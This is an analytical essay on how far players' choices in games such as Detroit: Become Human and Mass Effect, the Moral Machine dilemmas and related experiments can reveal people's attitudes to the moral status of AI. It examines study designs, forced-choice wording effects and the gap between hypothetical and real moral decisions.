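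Game design can also turn players against unattractive machines. During the mission on Rannoch, players destroy dozens of Geth soldiers before deciding the fate of the species. Those kills are poor evidence that players think machines have no moral status, since the soldiers shoot on sight and the player cannot get past them peacefully. *Players' Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds* (Melzer and Holl, 2020) reviews research on how games make violence comfortable. Games justify the violence or strip the victims of human qualities, and players can also remind themselves that the victims are only pixels. The same person can spare Legion an hour later. It would be odd to treat only one of these acts as the player's real attitude to machines, unless there is some independent reason to think the menu choice reflects that attitude better.

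### Rewards, approval and the clock

Peace on Rannoch brings both fleets into the final war, which strengthens Shepard's side more than either alternative. A player who cares only about winning therefore has good reason to choose it. To separate this motive from concern for the Geth, BioWare would have had to make peace a military disadvantage for some players, for example by having both fleets suffer heavy losses.

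*Detroit* rewards kindness more subtly. Bubnowska mentions that saving the stranded fish in the opening chapter earns the player a short scene, which teaches them that the game responds to good deeds. The console's trophy system, however, rewards players for reaching both the most peaceful and the most violent outcomes, so a trophy collector will at some point have to treat androids badly.

Other characters' approval is a reward too. In one of the scenes that Wright and Denisova showed their interviewees, Connor can shoot or spare a fleeing android called Traci. If he spares her, the player sees a message that his human partner, Hank, approves. One interviewee admitted to making choices in *Detroit* "to get on [Hank's] good side". So a player may spare an android to please Hank, a policeman who hates androids at the start of the story.

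Some games also score the player's morality on a visible meter. Wright and Denisova cite research by Ryan and colleagues (2023) in which the meter made little difference when the right choice was intuitively clear but could sway players when it was ambiguous. That research was not about AI, but if the finding carries over, signals from a game's designers will most influence players on the questions they are least sure about, which surely include the moral status of machines.

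Time limits may also affect players' choices. In the *Kill or Spare* experiment, players of *Detroit* took the moral option in 72 per cent of timed decisions and 65.5 per cent of untimed ones. Holl and Melzer, in *To Kill or Not to Kill*, a conference poster about the same experiment, call this comparison quasi-experimental because the game's designers had already fixed which decisions were timed, so it has the same weakness as the comparison in the world statistics. If a kind first impulse explained the difference, people who answered untimed decisions quickly might also choose differently from those who took their time. But response time was significantly related to choice in only two of the five untimed decisions. One respondent to Wright and Denisova's survey said instead that time limits made them panic and pick things.

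### Whether players choose as themselves

These influences would matter less if players mostly ignored them and did what they would do in real life, and there is a good deal of evidence that many players try to.

Arrambide and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 players of *Detroit* and gave them a questionnaire about their moral intuitions. Their paper, *"I Don't Want To Shoot The Android"*, concluded that players translate their real-life moral intuitions into decisions in the game. How much players cared about the characters also influenced them. Lagrange objects that the study overlooks how often *Detroit* sets the moral option against the interests of the character the player controls. If so, players guided by affection for a character will often choose differently from those guided by principle, and it matters which is guiding them. A study of 19 people can show that both kinds of reasoning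 occur, but not how common each is.

Lagrange's own survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents rated how often they had made choices for each of various reasons during their first playthrough, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (all the time).

| Reason for choosing | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It was what I would do | 5.50 |
| It benefited my favourite character | 4.50 |
| It fitted the character's personality | 3.62 |
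| It seemed most interesting for the story | 3.61 |
| It was the worst option and I wanted to see what would happen | 1.00 |

Acting as oneself is the top-rated motive and mischief is rare, but the other three motives are fairly common. A player could have several motives at once and rate them all highly, so the ratings don't separate sincere choices from insincere ones. Lagrange also warns that fans answering a survey about their favourite game may want to look good.

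Earlier work on other games is less exposed to that worry because researchers watched people play. In *Mirrored morality*, Weaver and Lewis (2012) asked 75 people which moral values they held most strongly, then had them play the opening act of *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. Most made moral decisions and treated the characters much as they would treat real people. Their questionnaire answers predicted some of the differences between them, which is modest evidence of convergent validity, and players who behaved badly felt more guilt. Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel (2012) found that people who cared strongly about a particular value seldom violated it in a game, while those who cared little about it did so more or less at random. Lange (2014) surveyed players for *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* and found that most preferred to be good, at least the first time through.

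None of these three studies was about AI, and the result of Joeckel and colleagues makes it harder to apply them to AI. Most people have strong views about harming a child, which a game can draw on, but many have never thought about what they might owe a machine. If their choices about androids are close to random with respect to moral concern for machines, the plot, the rewards and the character's face can influence those choices more.

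### What changed when researchers assigned a role

*Kill or Spare* directly tested whether a role changes what players do. Each of the 101 participants played four chapters of *Detroit* in a laboratory, which took a little under an hour. Their average age was 23, and they played games for about four hours a week. Before starting, 39 of them read a description that presented their character as morally engaged, 42 read one that presented him as morally disengaged, and 20 read no description. The researchers recorded up to 13 moral decisions for each person.

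The descriptions made no detectable difference. Participants took the moral option 69.9 per cent of the time with the good character, 69.7 per cent with the bad one and 67.5 per cent with neither. Holl, Steffgen and Melzer (2022) conclude from these results that players generally prefer to act morally however their character is described. This is the best experimental support for the view that players apply their own morals in games.

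Individual scores varied so much that an experiment of this size could easily have missed a difference of up to about seven percentage points between the good and bad descriptions. A page of text is also a weak way to assign a role. Participants then spent most of an hour with Connor, who has a face, a voice and a partner to impress, and they may have forgotten the page within minutes. The poster reports only that these texts were unsuccessful in altering decisions, and a game's whole script might have a much larger effect.

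The average also hides large differences between scenes. Participants chose the moral option significantly more often in eight of the 13 decisions and the immoral option significantly more often in two. The remaining three showed no clear majority. The same people, with the same values, made all of these choices in one game on one afternoon. An article based on just one scene could therefore report that players are kind or that they are unkind, depending on the scene.

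Players who thought aloud during a game gave more mixed reasons for their choices than players give afterwards. Melzer and Holl describe a study of *Fallout 3* players by Krcmar and Cingel (2016), in which about 54 per cent of the considerations players voiced were moral, such as wanting to help a town that felt like home. The other 46 per cent were strategic, such as helping someone to earn the game's currency. Melzer and Holl add that a choice can be an accident, since people get distracted and press the wrong button. Some players choose to do wrong for fun or to try something that would be taboo in real life.

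### Players who act a part

Most of Wright and Denisova's participants relied on their own morals, especially on a first playthrough. Several later acted against those morals to see other endings, and some chose from the start to play someone unlike themselves. One survey respondent deliberately played *Mass Effect 3* as someone who denied that artificial beings could be sentient.

This respondent consistently applied a view about AI sentience that they don't hold. They also said the androids' treatment in *Detroit* was unfair. If they stayed in character on Rannoch, BioWare's log records them as an opponent of the machines, while *Detroit*'s log probably records them as a supporter. Neither studio could tell from its own data that one of these positions was an act. We can't estimate how common this is from one respondent in 30. But it may be more common for this subject than for most, because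 doubting that machines have minds is an easy and interesting part to play in a story about machines.

Even people who play as themselves may play a better version of themselves. One interviewee treats a first playthrough as a chance to show both the character and themselves at their best. Another tries to help people first in every game. Such choices reveal something about players' ideals, but they are weaker evidence of what players think they are obliged to do. They also express the same value whether the character in trouble is an android, an elf or a farmer.

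BioWare's 2021 figures offer rare evidence of how consistent players are over time, because they link two decisions by the same people. Players who spared the rachni queen in the first game meet her again in the third, and 93 per cent of them saved her a second time. Players who had killed her meet a copy made by the Reapers, and only 33 per cent of them saved it. This pattern could reflect a stable attitude to the species, but it could equally reflect a stable role, with some players keeping Shepard ruthless across the games. The two groups' choices also had different consequences, since the real queen helps in the war and the copy turns on Shepard's allies. The rachni are living creatures rather than AI, but linked choices about the Geth would be just as hard to interpret.

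### From androids that feel to machines that might

Even if every player chose sincerely, on a first playthrough, without a guide and with every option available, they would be applying their own values to facts set by the writers. A reader can grieve for a ghost in a novel without believing in ghosts. Similarly, someone who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can free an android in a story where it plainly does, without contradicting themselves.

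Suppose people help a machine whenever *p* × *w* is greater than *c*, where *p* is how likely they think it is that the machine can feel, *w* is how much its feelings would matter to them, and *c* is how much they give up by helping. In *Detroit*, the story pushes *p* close to 1, and *c* is usually small. Almost any player whose *w* is above zero will then help, whether an android's suffering matters to them as much as a person's or only about as much as a mouse's.

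Outside the game, *p* might be 0.05 for a given system, though people disagree about it enormously. Suppose a person has a *w* of 10 and helping has a cost of 1. They would help in the story, where 1 × 10 is well above the cost, but not with the real system, where 0.05 × 10 is only 0.5, even though their values are the same. These numbers are invented, and few people reason so neatly. But if a story fixes *p* near 1, the percentage of players who help can't show where they would stop helping as the evidence got weaker, and disputes about actual AI systems are largely about that point.

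A game can be informative even when it stipulates that its machines have minds. Players of a scene in *Detroit* face much the same conditional question as respondents to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, and the scene may draw a more considered answer from people who find the survey version too abstract to take seriously. A game could therefore provide some evidence of what people think they would owe a machine that certainly had feelings. Researchers would still have to account for the fact that the machine in the game is also innocent, articulate, in danger and played by an attractive actor.

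To study the doubtful cases, studios could randomly assign players to different versions of one scene, in which the android's distress is unmistakable, ambiguous or quite possibly a programmed sales technique, while keeping the plot and rewards the same. If the share of players who help the android fell as the evidence weakened, they would be responding to whether it can feel, whereas an unchanged share would mean they were responding to something else, perhaps the android's face.

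## How online dilemmas word and force the choice

The Moral Machine, the website with dilemmas about self-driving cars, has the random variation that commercial games lack. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened it in June 2016. Each dilemma shows a car about to kill one of two groups, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people. The dilemmas are about how an AI should treat people and animals, so the results are not evidence of what people think about AI moral status. But many scenes with androids have the same two-option format, and the research on self-driving cars shows how that format affects people's answers.

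### How the Moral Machine works

The researchers call the site a "serious game". After each session of 13 dilemmas, visitors can see which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most and how their priorities compare with everyone else's, and they can share the result on social media. Someone could therefore play again to get a different profile, as players of *Detroit* replay it to see another ending. To check whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues analysed only each visitor's first completed session, before any summary had appeared. The effects kept the same direction and order of size.

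Each session has thirteen dilemmas, and each group in a dilemma has between one and five characters. Two dilemmas test each of six contrasts: women and men, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more and fewer characters. The remaining dilemma is completely random. The software randomly decides which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Jaywalking is therefore about as common among young characters as among old ones, so a dislike of jaywalkers can't explain a preference for the young.

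For each contrast, Awad and colleagues estimated an average marginal component effect. This is how often visitors spare characters with one attribute minus how often they spare those with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varies.

In a hypothetical set of 200 dilemmas, visitors choose between sparing children and sparing elderly people. In the 100 dilemmas where the children are crossing legally, visitors spare them 90 times. In the 100 where the children are jaywalking, visitors spare them 60 times. The children survive in 150 of the 200 dilemmas, or 75 per cent, and the elderly people survive in 25 per cent, so the effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The effect of age measured on the Moral Machine was 0.49.

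Very different groups of visitors can produce the same effect, so it does not show what share of people favour the young.

| What visitors do | How often the children survive | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone spares the children three times out of four | 75% | 0.50 |
| Half always spare the children, and half ignore age | 75% | 0.50 |
| Three-quarters always spare the children, and a quarter always spare the elderly people | 75% | 0.50 |

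Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favored women, fit people and people of high social status, but less strongly.

### Twenty characters and no machines

The site's 20 characters are a man, a woman, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an athlete and an executive of each sex, a large man, a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. None is a robot or other AI. Visitors decide whom a machine should save, and no dilemma is about whether machines themselves matter.

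Adding a robot to the list would not fully solve this. The strong preference for humans over pets doesn't show that visitors think pets have no moral status, since someone who would always save a stranger over a dog may still think it seriously wrong to hurt the dog. Likewise, if people always saved a human over a robot, the robot might matter to them as much as a dog does or no more than a parked car. To find out which, researchers would also have to ask people to choose between the robot and the dog, and between the robot and the car.

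### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine uses forced choices, meaning questions that allow only the listed options, so a visitor who thinks cars should ignore whether someone is a man or a woman cannot say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this format affects the results. They recruited 2,352 people from panels that roughly matched the British and American populations and asked them eight questions about how to program self-driving cars. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to a forced version, in which they had to say, for example, whether cars should kill children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other 1,223 had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

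The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, even though Bigman and Gray used different participants and much simpler questions. In the forced version, 87.7 per cent of people chose to save women over men. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

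The two gender figures are compatible because a forced choice measures which way people lean when they need a tie-breaker, even if they do not want carmakers to program that leaning into cars. If the people who wanted equal treatment had no leaning, they would have split about evenly when forced to choose, and only about 51 per cent of the forced answers would have favoured women. The actual figure was far higher, so most people must lean towards saving women.

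Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans to choose between a car that considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people would die, and one that also considered age, gender and status. Of these respondents, 89.9 per cent chose the first car. Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

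This research is about human victims, but scenes with AI characters can have the same problem. A player of *Detroit* who wants Chloe to stay with her memory intact cannot choose that. In *Mass Effect 3*, players who could not make peace on Rannoch had to let either the Geth or the Quarians die. Their choice may be a tie-breaker, like the preference for women, so it is weak evidence that they think one people matters more than the other.

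### How the wording changes the third option

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accept that visitors to their site could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. But they point out that Bigman and Gray's first two options contain the word "kill" and the third, equal treatment, does not, which makes it sound more attractive. An equally accurate third option would be for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

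Bigman and Gray anticipated part of this objection. In another study, with 843 Americans, they changed the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But Awad and colleagues compared the two sets of results and found that the share choosing equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On the question about jaywalking, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

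The new wording may not account for the whole fall, because the first study used British and American panels that roughly matched the population, while the second used an American online panel that did not. Randomly assigning the two wordings to people from the same panel would isolate the effect of the wording. Still, the fall is so large that the 97.9 per cent for gender, like the other figures, should not be treated as the exact share of the public that wants equality.

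The word "equally" is also vague. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it specifies what a car should ignore but not what the car should do. A car that always stays on course ignores gender but gives the person in its path no chance, whereas one that chooses at random gives both people the same chance. To see whether the difference matters, the researchers gave 102 people nine dilemmas each, with a concrete rule as the third option. Participants chose the rule 76 per cent of the time when it was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was to choose at random, and 61 per cent when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

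Some of those who chose to stay on course may just dislike a car swerving into someone, so the 76 per cent doesn't measure impartiality alone. Comparing the studies is still informative, because the wording seems to matter much more for age than for gender.

| Third option | Respondents | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray) | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
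| Ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill (Bigman and Gray) | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a concrete rule, such as staying on course (Paulo and colleagues) | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

A large majority wanted cars to ignore gender under every wording. A majority also wanted cars to ignore age, but that majority disappeared once people saw what ignoring age would involve. The last sample is small and the studies differ in other ways, so it is uncertain exactly how far support fell.

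The same vagueness would affect a question about AI. Many people might agree that a sentient android and a human deserve equal treatment, but far fewer might accept a rescuer tossing a coin to decide which one to save.

### What the sliders add

Awad and colleagues also had data from a third method. After finishing a session, visitors to the Moral Machine could use a page with one slider for each preference, and 585,531 people did. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant treating them equally. The page had no loaded wording about killing.

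The sliders agreed with the strong preferences from the dilemmas for saving humans, more lives, the young and people who cross legally, and equality was not the most common answer for any of these. It was the most common answer for gender, fitness, whether to save pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car should swerve, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences. The results clearly conflicted only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but put the slider in the middle. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have picked up an implicit bias that the same people would probably not want a car to act on.

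The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests, because each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference from the dilemmas they had just completed. People often adjust too little from a starting point, and they may also want to look consistent. More than 99 per cent of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-adjusted one. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among those who did move each slider, which reduces the concern, but those people had also seen the starting position.

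### Which preferences survive a change of method

Bigman and Gray established that a forced choice can't distinguish what people want a car to do from how they would break a tie. The reply by Awad and colleagues does not refute this. They argue that visitors who wanted age to be ignored could have ignored it themselves, and that if millions had done so, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list. But if half of all visitors had ignored age, the effect would still have been about 0.50 (first table, second row).

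The reply does show that direct questions have problems too. People may say what sounds good, and changing a few words in a question can shift the result by a quarter of the sample. Awad and colleagues also raise the possibility that people have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified", in which case no wording would reveal their true answer because they don't have one yet.

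People strongly preferred saving more lives under all three methods, so this preference counts as a stable attitude. The preference for saving women largely disappeared when people could choose to treat men and women equally, so it does not reflect an attitude to how cars should behave. Preferences about age fall somewhere in between. Attitudes to AI moral status are probably even more sensitive to wording because the subject is less familiar, though research on cars can't prove this.

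### Dilemmas with a robot among the victims

In *Saving the robot or the human?*, by Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019), participants had to say whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a robot with human features or a robot that clearly looked like a machine, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a statement from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works. Some participants first read a story in which the robot had thoughts, experiences or compassion.

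These stories made people less willing to sacrifice the robot. According to *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, people still sacrificed robots more often than humans, but some refused to sacrifice a robot even to save people. A second experiment separated two traits that the humanising stories had combined. People were less willing to sacrifice a robot described as having feelings than one described as able to act on its own initiative.

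Markus Paulus, one of the researchers, concludes in LMU's statement that participants attributed "a certain moral status to the robot". This is a reasonable interpretation of the difference between the stories. People often refuse to sacrifice anyone in such dilemmas because they dislike causing harm directly, so a refusal alone would show little about the robot. But that reluctance applies whichever story they read, so it can't easily explain why the robot's feelings made a difference.

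As in *Detroit*, the robot's feelings are a premise of the story, so the result doesn't measure views of real robots. Human lives are also at stake, so people who think the robot matters may still choose not to spare it. The share who spare it is therefore a poor estimate of the share who think it matters.

### Which features of an AI win moral consideration

A choice to save an android in a game can't show which of its features led the player to save it. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, separated the effects of such features with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. Awad and colleagues used the same method for the Moral Machine, but in this study the AI is the possible victim.

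The 1,163 participants, Americans from an online panel, each saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven features from a list of 11. Ladak and colleagues worded the features as behaviour, such as "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions", so that people who think machines can't feel would not have to accept a premise they reject.

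For most features, the table compares an AI that has the feature "to a great extent" with one that does not have it at all.

| Feature of the AI | Increase in the chance of being chosen as more wrong to harm |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 points |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 points |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18.4 points |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 points |
| Has a human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 points |
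| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 points |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 points |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 points |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 points |
| Is highly intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | 8.4 points |

The eleventh feature was the AI's purpose. Companions did better than AI for entertainment (by 11.5 points), business (9.9 points) or scientific experiments (8.2 points).

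Participants always chose one of the two beings, so the average description won half of its comparisons. The published effects imply, for example, that an AI which acted on moral judgements to a great extent won about 62 per cent of the time, and one which didn't do so at all won about 38 per cent.

Four of the five largest effects are for features that make an AI pleasant or safe to have around. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening and give it moral consideration only if it means well. If so, the question about harm partly measures approval of the AI's character. That is partly defensible on some philosophical accounts, such as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's, which counts a sense of justice among the grounds of personhood. But cooperating with humans is hard to defend as a ground of moral status, since an animal that bites people can suffer as much as one that doesn't.

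A robot-like body raised an AI's chances by 6.6 points, less than half the effect of a human-like body. Character design may therefore distort comparisons between games. Chloe has a human-like body, expresses emotions and keeps the player company, whereas most of the Geth look like machines and shoot at the player. More players might free Chloe than save the Geth even if the players of both games had identical views on AI.

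The experiment also forced participants to choose between the two beings. They could not answer that harming either would be equally wrong, or that harming neither would be wrong. Someone who thinks AIs have no moral status still had to choose, and may have picked whichever being sounded more human. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half mentioned features that made an AI seem more human. The effects therefore show which features matter most when people compare AIs, not how many people think that any AI matters. To measure that, Ladak and colleagues asked a separate seven-point question about whether it could ever be wrong to harm an artificial being. A game that reports only which android players saved does not measure this.

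### Varying autonomy and sentience separately

Pauketat and colleagues avoided forced choices by using rating scales, on which people can reject moral consideration for AI altogether. In their four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In the sentient version, a cool breeze gave Corion "intense pleasure", while in the non-sentient version Corion felt nothing. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations, while in the other it stayed off until someone needed it. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

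Participants rated Corion's mind, then rated AI in general on two scales of moral consideration. One was about how AI should be treated, for example whether it deserves respect. The other was about whether fairness considerations apply to AI.

The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy, which raised the treatment score by 0.44 standard deviations and the fairness score by 0.33. The second, with 256 people, varied only sentience, which raised the scores by less, 0.24 (not quite statistically significant) and 0.26. The third and fourth, with 741 and 1,451 people, varied both features at once. In the third, sentience explained about 4 per cent of the variation in treatment scores and autonomy about 1 per cent. In the fourth, each explained about 2 per cent.

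This weakly supports the findings of Nijssen and Ladak and their colleagues that apparent feelings count for more than independence. Moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither feature. Either one raised it, and adding the other made little further difference, especially if Corion was already sentient.

When Pauketat and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the average effect was 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These figures are much larger than the effects on moral consideration because they also include effects on how sentient, autonomous and mentally capable Corion seemed. Quoting them as the effect on concern for AI would exaggerate that effect severalfold.

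In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived sentience from 6 to 69 on a scale of 0 to 100, but raised moral consideration for AI in general by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on scales of 1 to 7. Similarly, a player may free Chloe without changing their views of other machines. Players spend far longer with Chloe than participants spent with Corion, so a game might have a larger effect on general attitudes, but the number of players who free her doesn't measure that effect.

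The effects on policy views were even less consistent. Pauketat and colleagues asked about support for banning advanced forms of AI. Describing Corion as sentient increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Describing Corion as autonomous never changed support, but it made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy. A player could therefore feel concern for an android that plans its own escape and also become more afraid of AI, and a record of which players helped it escape would not measure that fear.

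## What changes when a choice has real consequences

A player who frees Chloe loses only her company on the menu screen, and visitors to the Moral Machine know that no car is about to hit anyone. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real. If this gap is large for choices about artificial minds, game statistics are a poor guide to how people would treat a machine they could really harm or had to pay to protect.

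The closest studies of the gap between hypothetical and real moral choices used mice and human volunteers, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Researchers have also watched people switch off robots and play money games with AI partners, but it is much less clear what the machine could lose in those experiments.

### A shifted average and a failed prediction

Real consequences can change how many people choose an option, which people choose it, or both. Suppose 66 out of 100 people say they would press a button, and 84 of the same 100 press it when the situation is real. Those 84 could include all 66 who said they would press it, or as few as 50 of them.

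| | Of the 66 who said yes | Of the 34 who said no | Total who press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers predict behaviour | 66 press | 18 press | 84 |
| Answers do not predict behaviour | 55 press | 29 press | 84 |

The average rises by 18 points in both rows. In the first row, everyone who said yes presses the button, compared with about half of those who said no, so a person's answer helps a researcher predict whether they will press it. In the second row, roughly 84 per cent of each group press it, so the answer doesn't help with that prediction.

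If real consequences shift the average choice by the same amount and in the same direction everywhere, and researchers can correct for the shift, they can still use game choices to estimate what share of the public would act in a certain way. It is more damaging to the claim that a choice measures an attitude if game choices don't predict what individuals do when the consequences are real, because an attitude should show up in more than one situation.

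### One mouse or five

The figures of 66 and 84 per cent come from two different groups of students in an experiment at Ghent University in Belgium. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) first gave students ten imaginary dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several. The students rated on a five-point scale how appropriate the sacrifice would be.

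One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock, and a second experimenter explained this to each student immediately afterwards. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

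In the laboratory, 16 per cent of students left the button alone, while 34 per cent of those who imagined the scene said they would leave it alone. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.017).

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether students' answers to the ten dilemmas predicted their choice about the mice. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link, and a higher one would mean that students who approved more of sacrifice were more likely to press the button. The odds ratio was 2.14 for the imagined choice, which was statistically significant, and 1.35 for the real one, which was not (p = 0.41). They concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has little predictive value for actual behaviour.

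Students' answers to the dilemmas did predict how the real choice felt to them. Those who approved more of sacrifice pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it. Similarly, a player's choice to free an android might predict how uneasy they would feel about wiping a real machine's memory, even if it didn't predict whether they would wipe it.

Students with more empathy for mice felt more uncomfortable but were no more or less likely to press the button. At least one mouse appeared certain to suffer whatever the student did, so someone who cares about mice could have chosen either option. The experiment therefore tested how people distribute harm among animals. A similar experiment with one robot and five robots would not show whether people think robots matter.

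### What the mouse experiment established

The paper drew several critical commentaries, which on the whole left the shift in the average standing but weakened the claim about individuals.

Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, pointed out that finding a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another does not show that the groups differ. Their direct test of the difference was not significant (p = 0.32). The published figures imply that the odds ratio for the real choice could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes the 2.14 from the imagined version.

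In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their study was far too small to settle this point. They still thought it somewhat more likely than not that the dilemmas predict imagined choices better than real ones. Timing also complicates the comparison, because students in the imagined version apparently answered about the mice in the same sitting as the ten dilemmas, whereas those who faced the real choice had at least a week in between. People who have just endorsed a principle ten times may well apply it again to be consistent.

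Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reanalysed the same data. The students had rated two options in each dilemma, sacrificing one person and refusing to, and the original analysis entered the two ratings separately. Plunkett and Greene used the difference between the ratings, because the real decision was a choice between the two options. The odds ratio for the laboratory choice rose to 1.56 (p = 0.077), which is suggestive but weak evidence of a link. They found no evidence against a link, whereas the original analysis had favoured no link by a factor of more than five.

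Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction discards information, because a student who strongly approves of both options gets the same score, zero, as one who strongly disapproves of both. Both sides have a point, and a reasonable change of scoring makes so much difference that the data don't seem to support a firm conclusion either way.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019), Colman, Gold and Pulford doubted that the students believed in the shocks at all. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shocks would follow, the students answered 55 per cent on average. Only 12 were completely certain, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. Most students reported feeling very uncomfortable. Even so, for many of them the choice was only partly real.

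Predicting behaviour may also not be the right test for hypothetical dilemmas. Bostyn and Roets agree with critics who argue that these dilemmas remain useful for studying how people think about right and wrong and how they judge each other. Plunkett and Greene add that dilemmas work best for comparing situations, such as diverting a trolley and pushing someone in front of it, and were never meant to be personality tests. This defence supports experiments that vary the details of a scene, but it doesn't support quoting a single percentage from a game as a measure of what people would do.

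### Why the shift has no fixed direction

In an earlier experiment, Colman and colleagues had found that real stakes made people less willing to sacrifice the few for the many. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five children. Researchers therefore can't adjust hypothetical answers by assuming that real stakes always increase this willingness.

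| Experiment | Would intervene, imagined | Intervened, real |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian students, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
| British participants, children's meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, children's meals | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets attribute the contrast to differences between the tasks. The meals would not have existed without the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever happened. The children were also on another continent and would eat weeks later, whereas the mice were in the room and the harm seemed imminent. Both explanations are plausible, but neither provides a correction for a new kind of victim such as an AI.

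Researchers also disagree about what causes the shift. Colman and colleagues suggest that people in a calm state misjudge how strong feelings will affect them. Bostyn and colleagues mention inexperience with such situations and a wish to look virtuous when an answer has no consequences. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of a leading theory of moral judgement, suggests more simply that people weigh the options in the same way both times but need less persuasion to act when the situation is real. If so, the average would shift, but people who were more inclined than others to act in the imagined situation would still be more inclined to act in the real one, as in the first row of the table about the 100 people.

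None of these experiments required the chooser to give anything up. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) describes one that did, which makes it a better model for decisions about AI. Participants could keep money or give it up to spare another person from electric shocks. To make the situation believable, the researchers had participants meet that person, see the room where the shocks would happen and receive a sample shock. They gave up less money than participants in a hypothetical version said they would.

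If this result carries over to machines, games will tend to overstate how far people would go for an AI when helping it means giving something up. Players rarely have to give up anything comparable to money, so they can sincerely want to save an android without having to find out how much they would sacrifice to do it.

### Shocks to human volunteers

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) reports two later studies, with 794 participants in total, that repeated the idea with people as victims and real shocks. Two weeks after answering a set of hypothetical dilemmas, each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. In one version, redirecting the shock meant walking up to the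 third person and pressing a button on their shoulder.

This time, people's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas predicted what they did. The paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay for the magazine Psyche, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". By a common convention in psychology, a moderate correlation is about 0.3 and a small one about 0.1. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the answers would account for, 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The 2018 conclusion that hypothetical answers have little predictive value was therefore too strong if "little" means none, but about right as a warning against using them to predict what a particular person will do.

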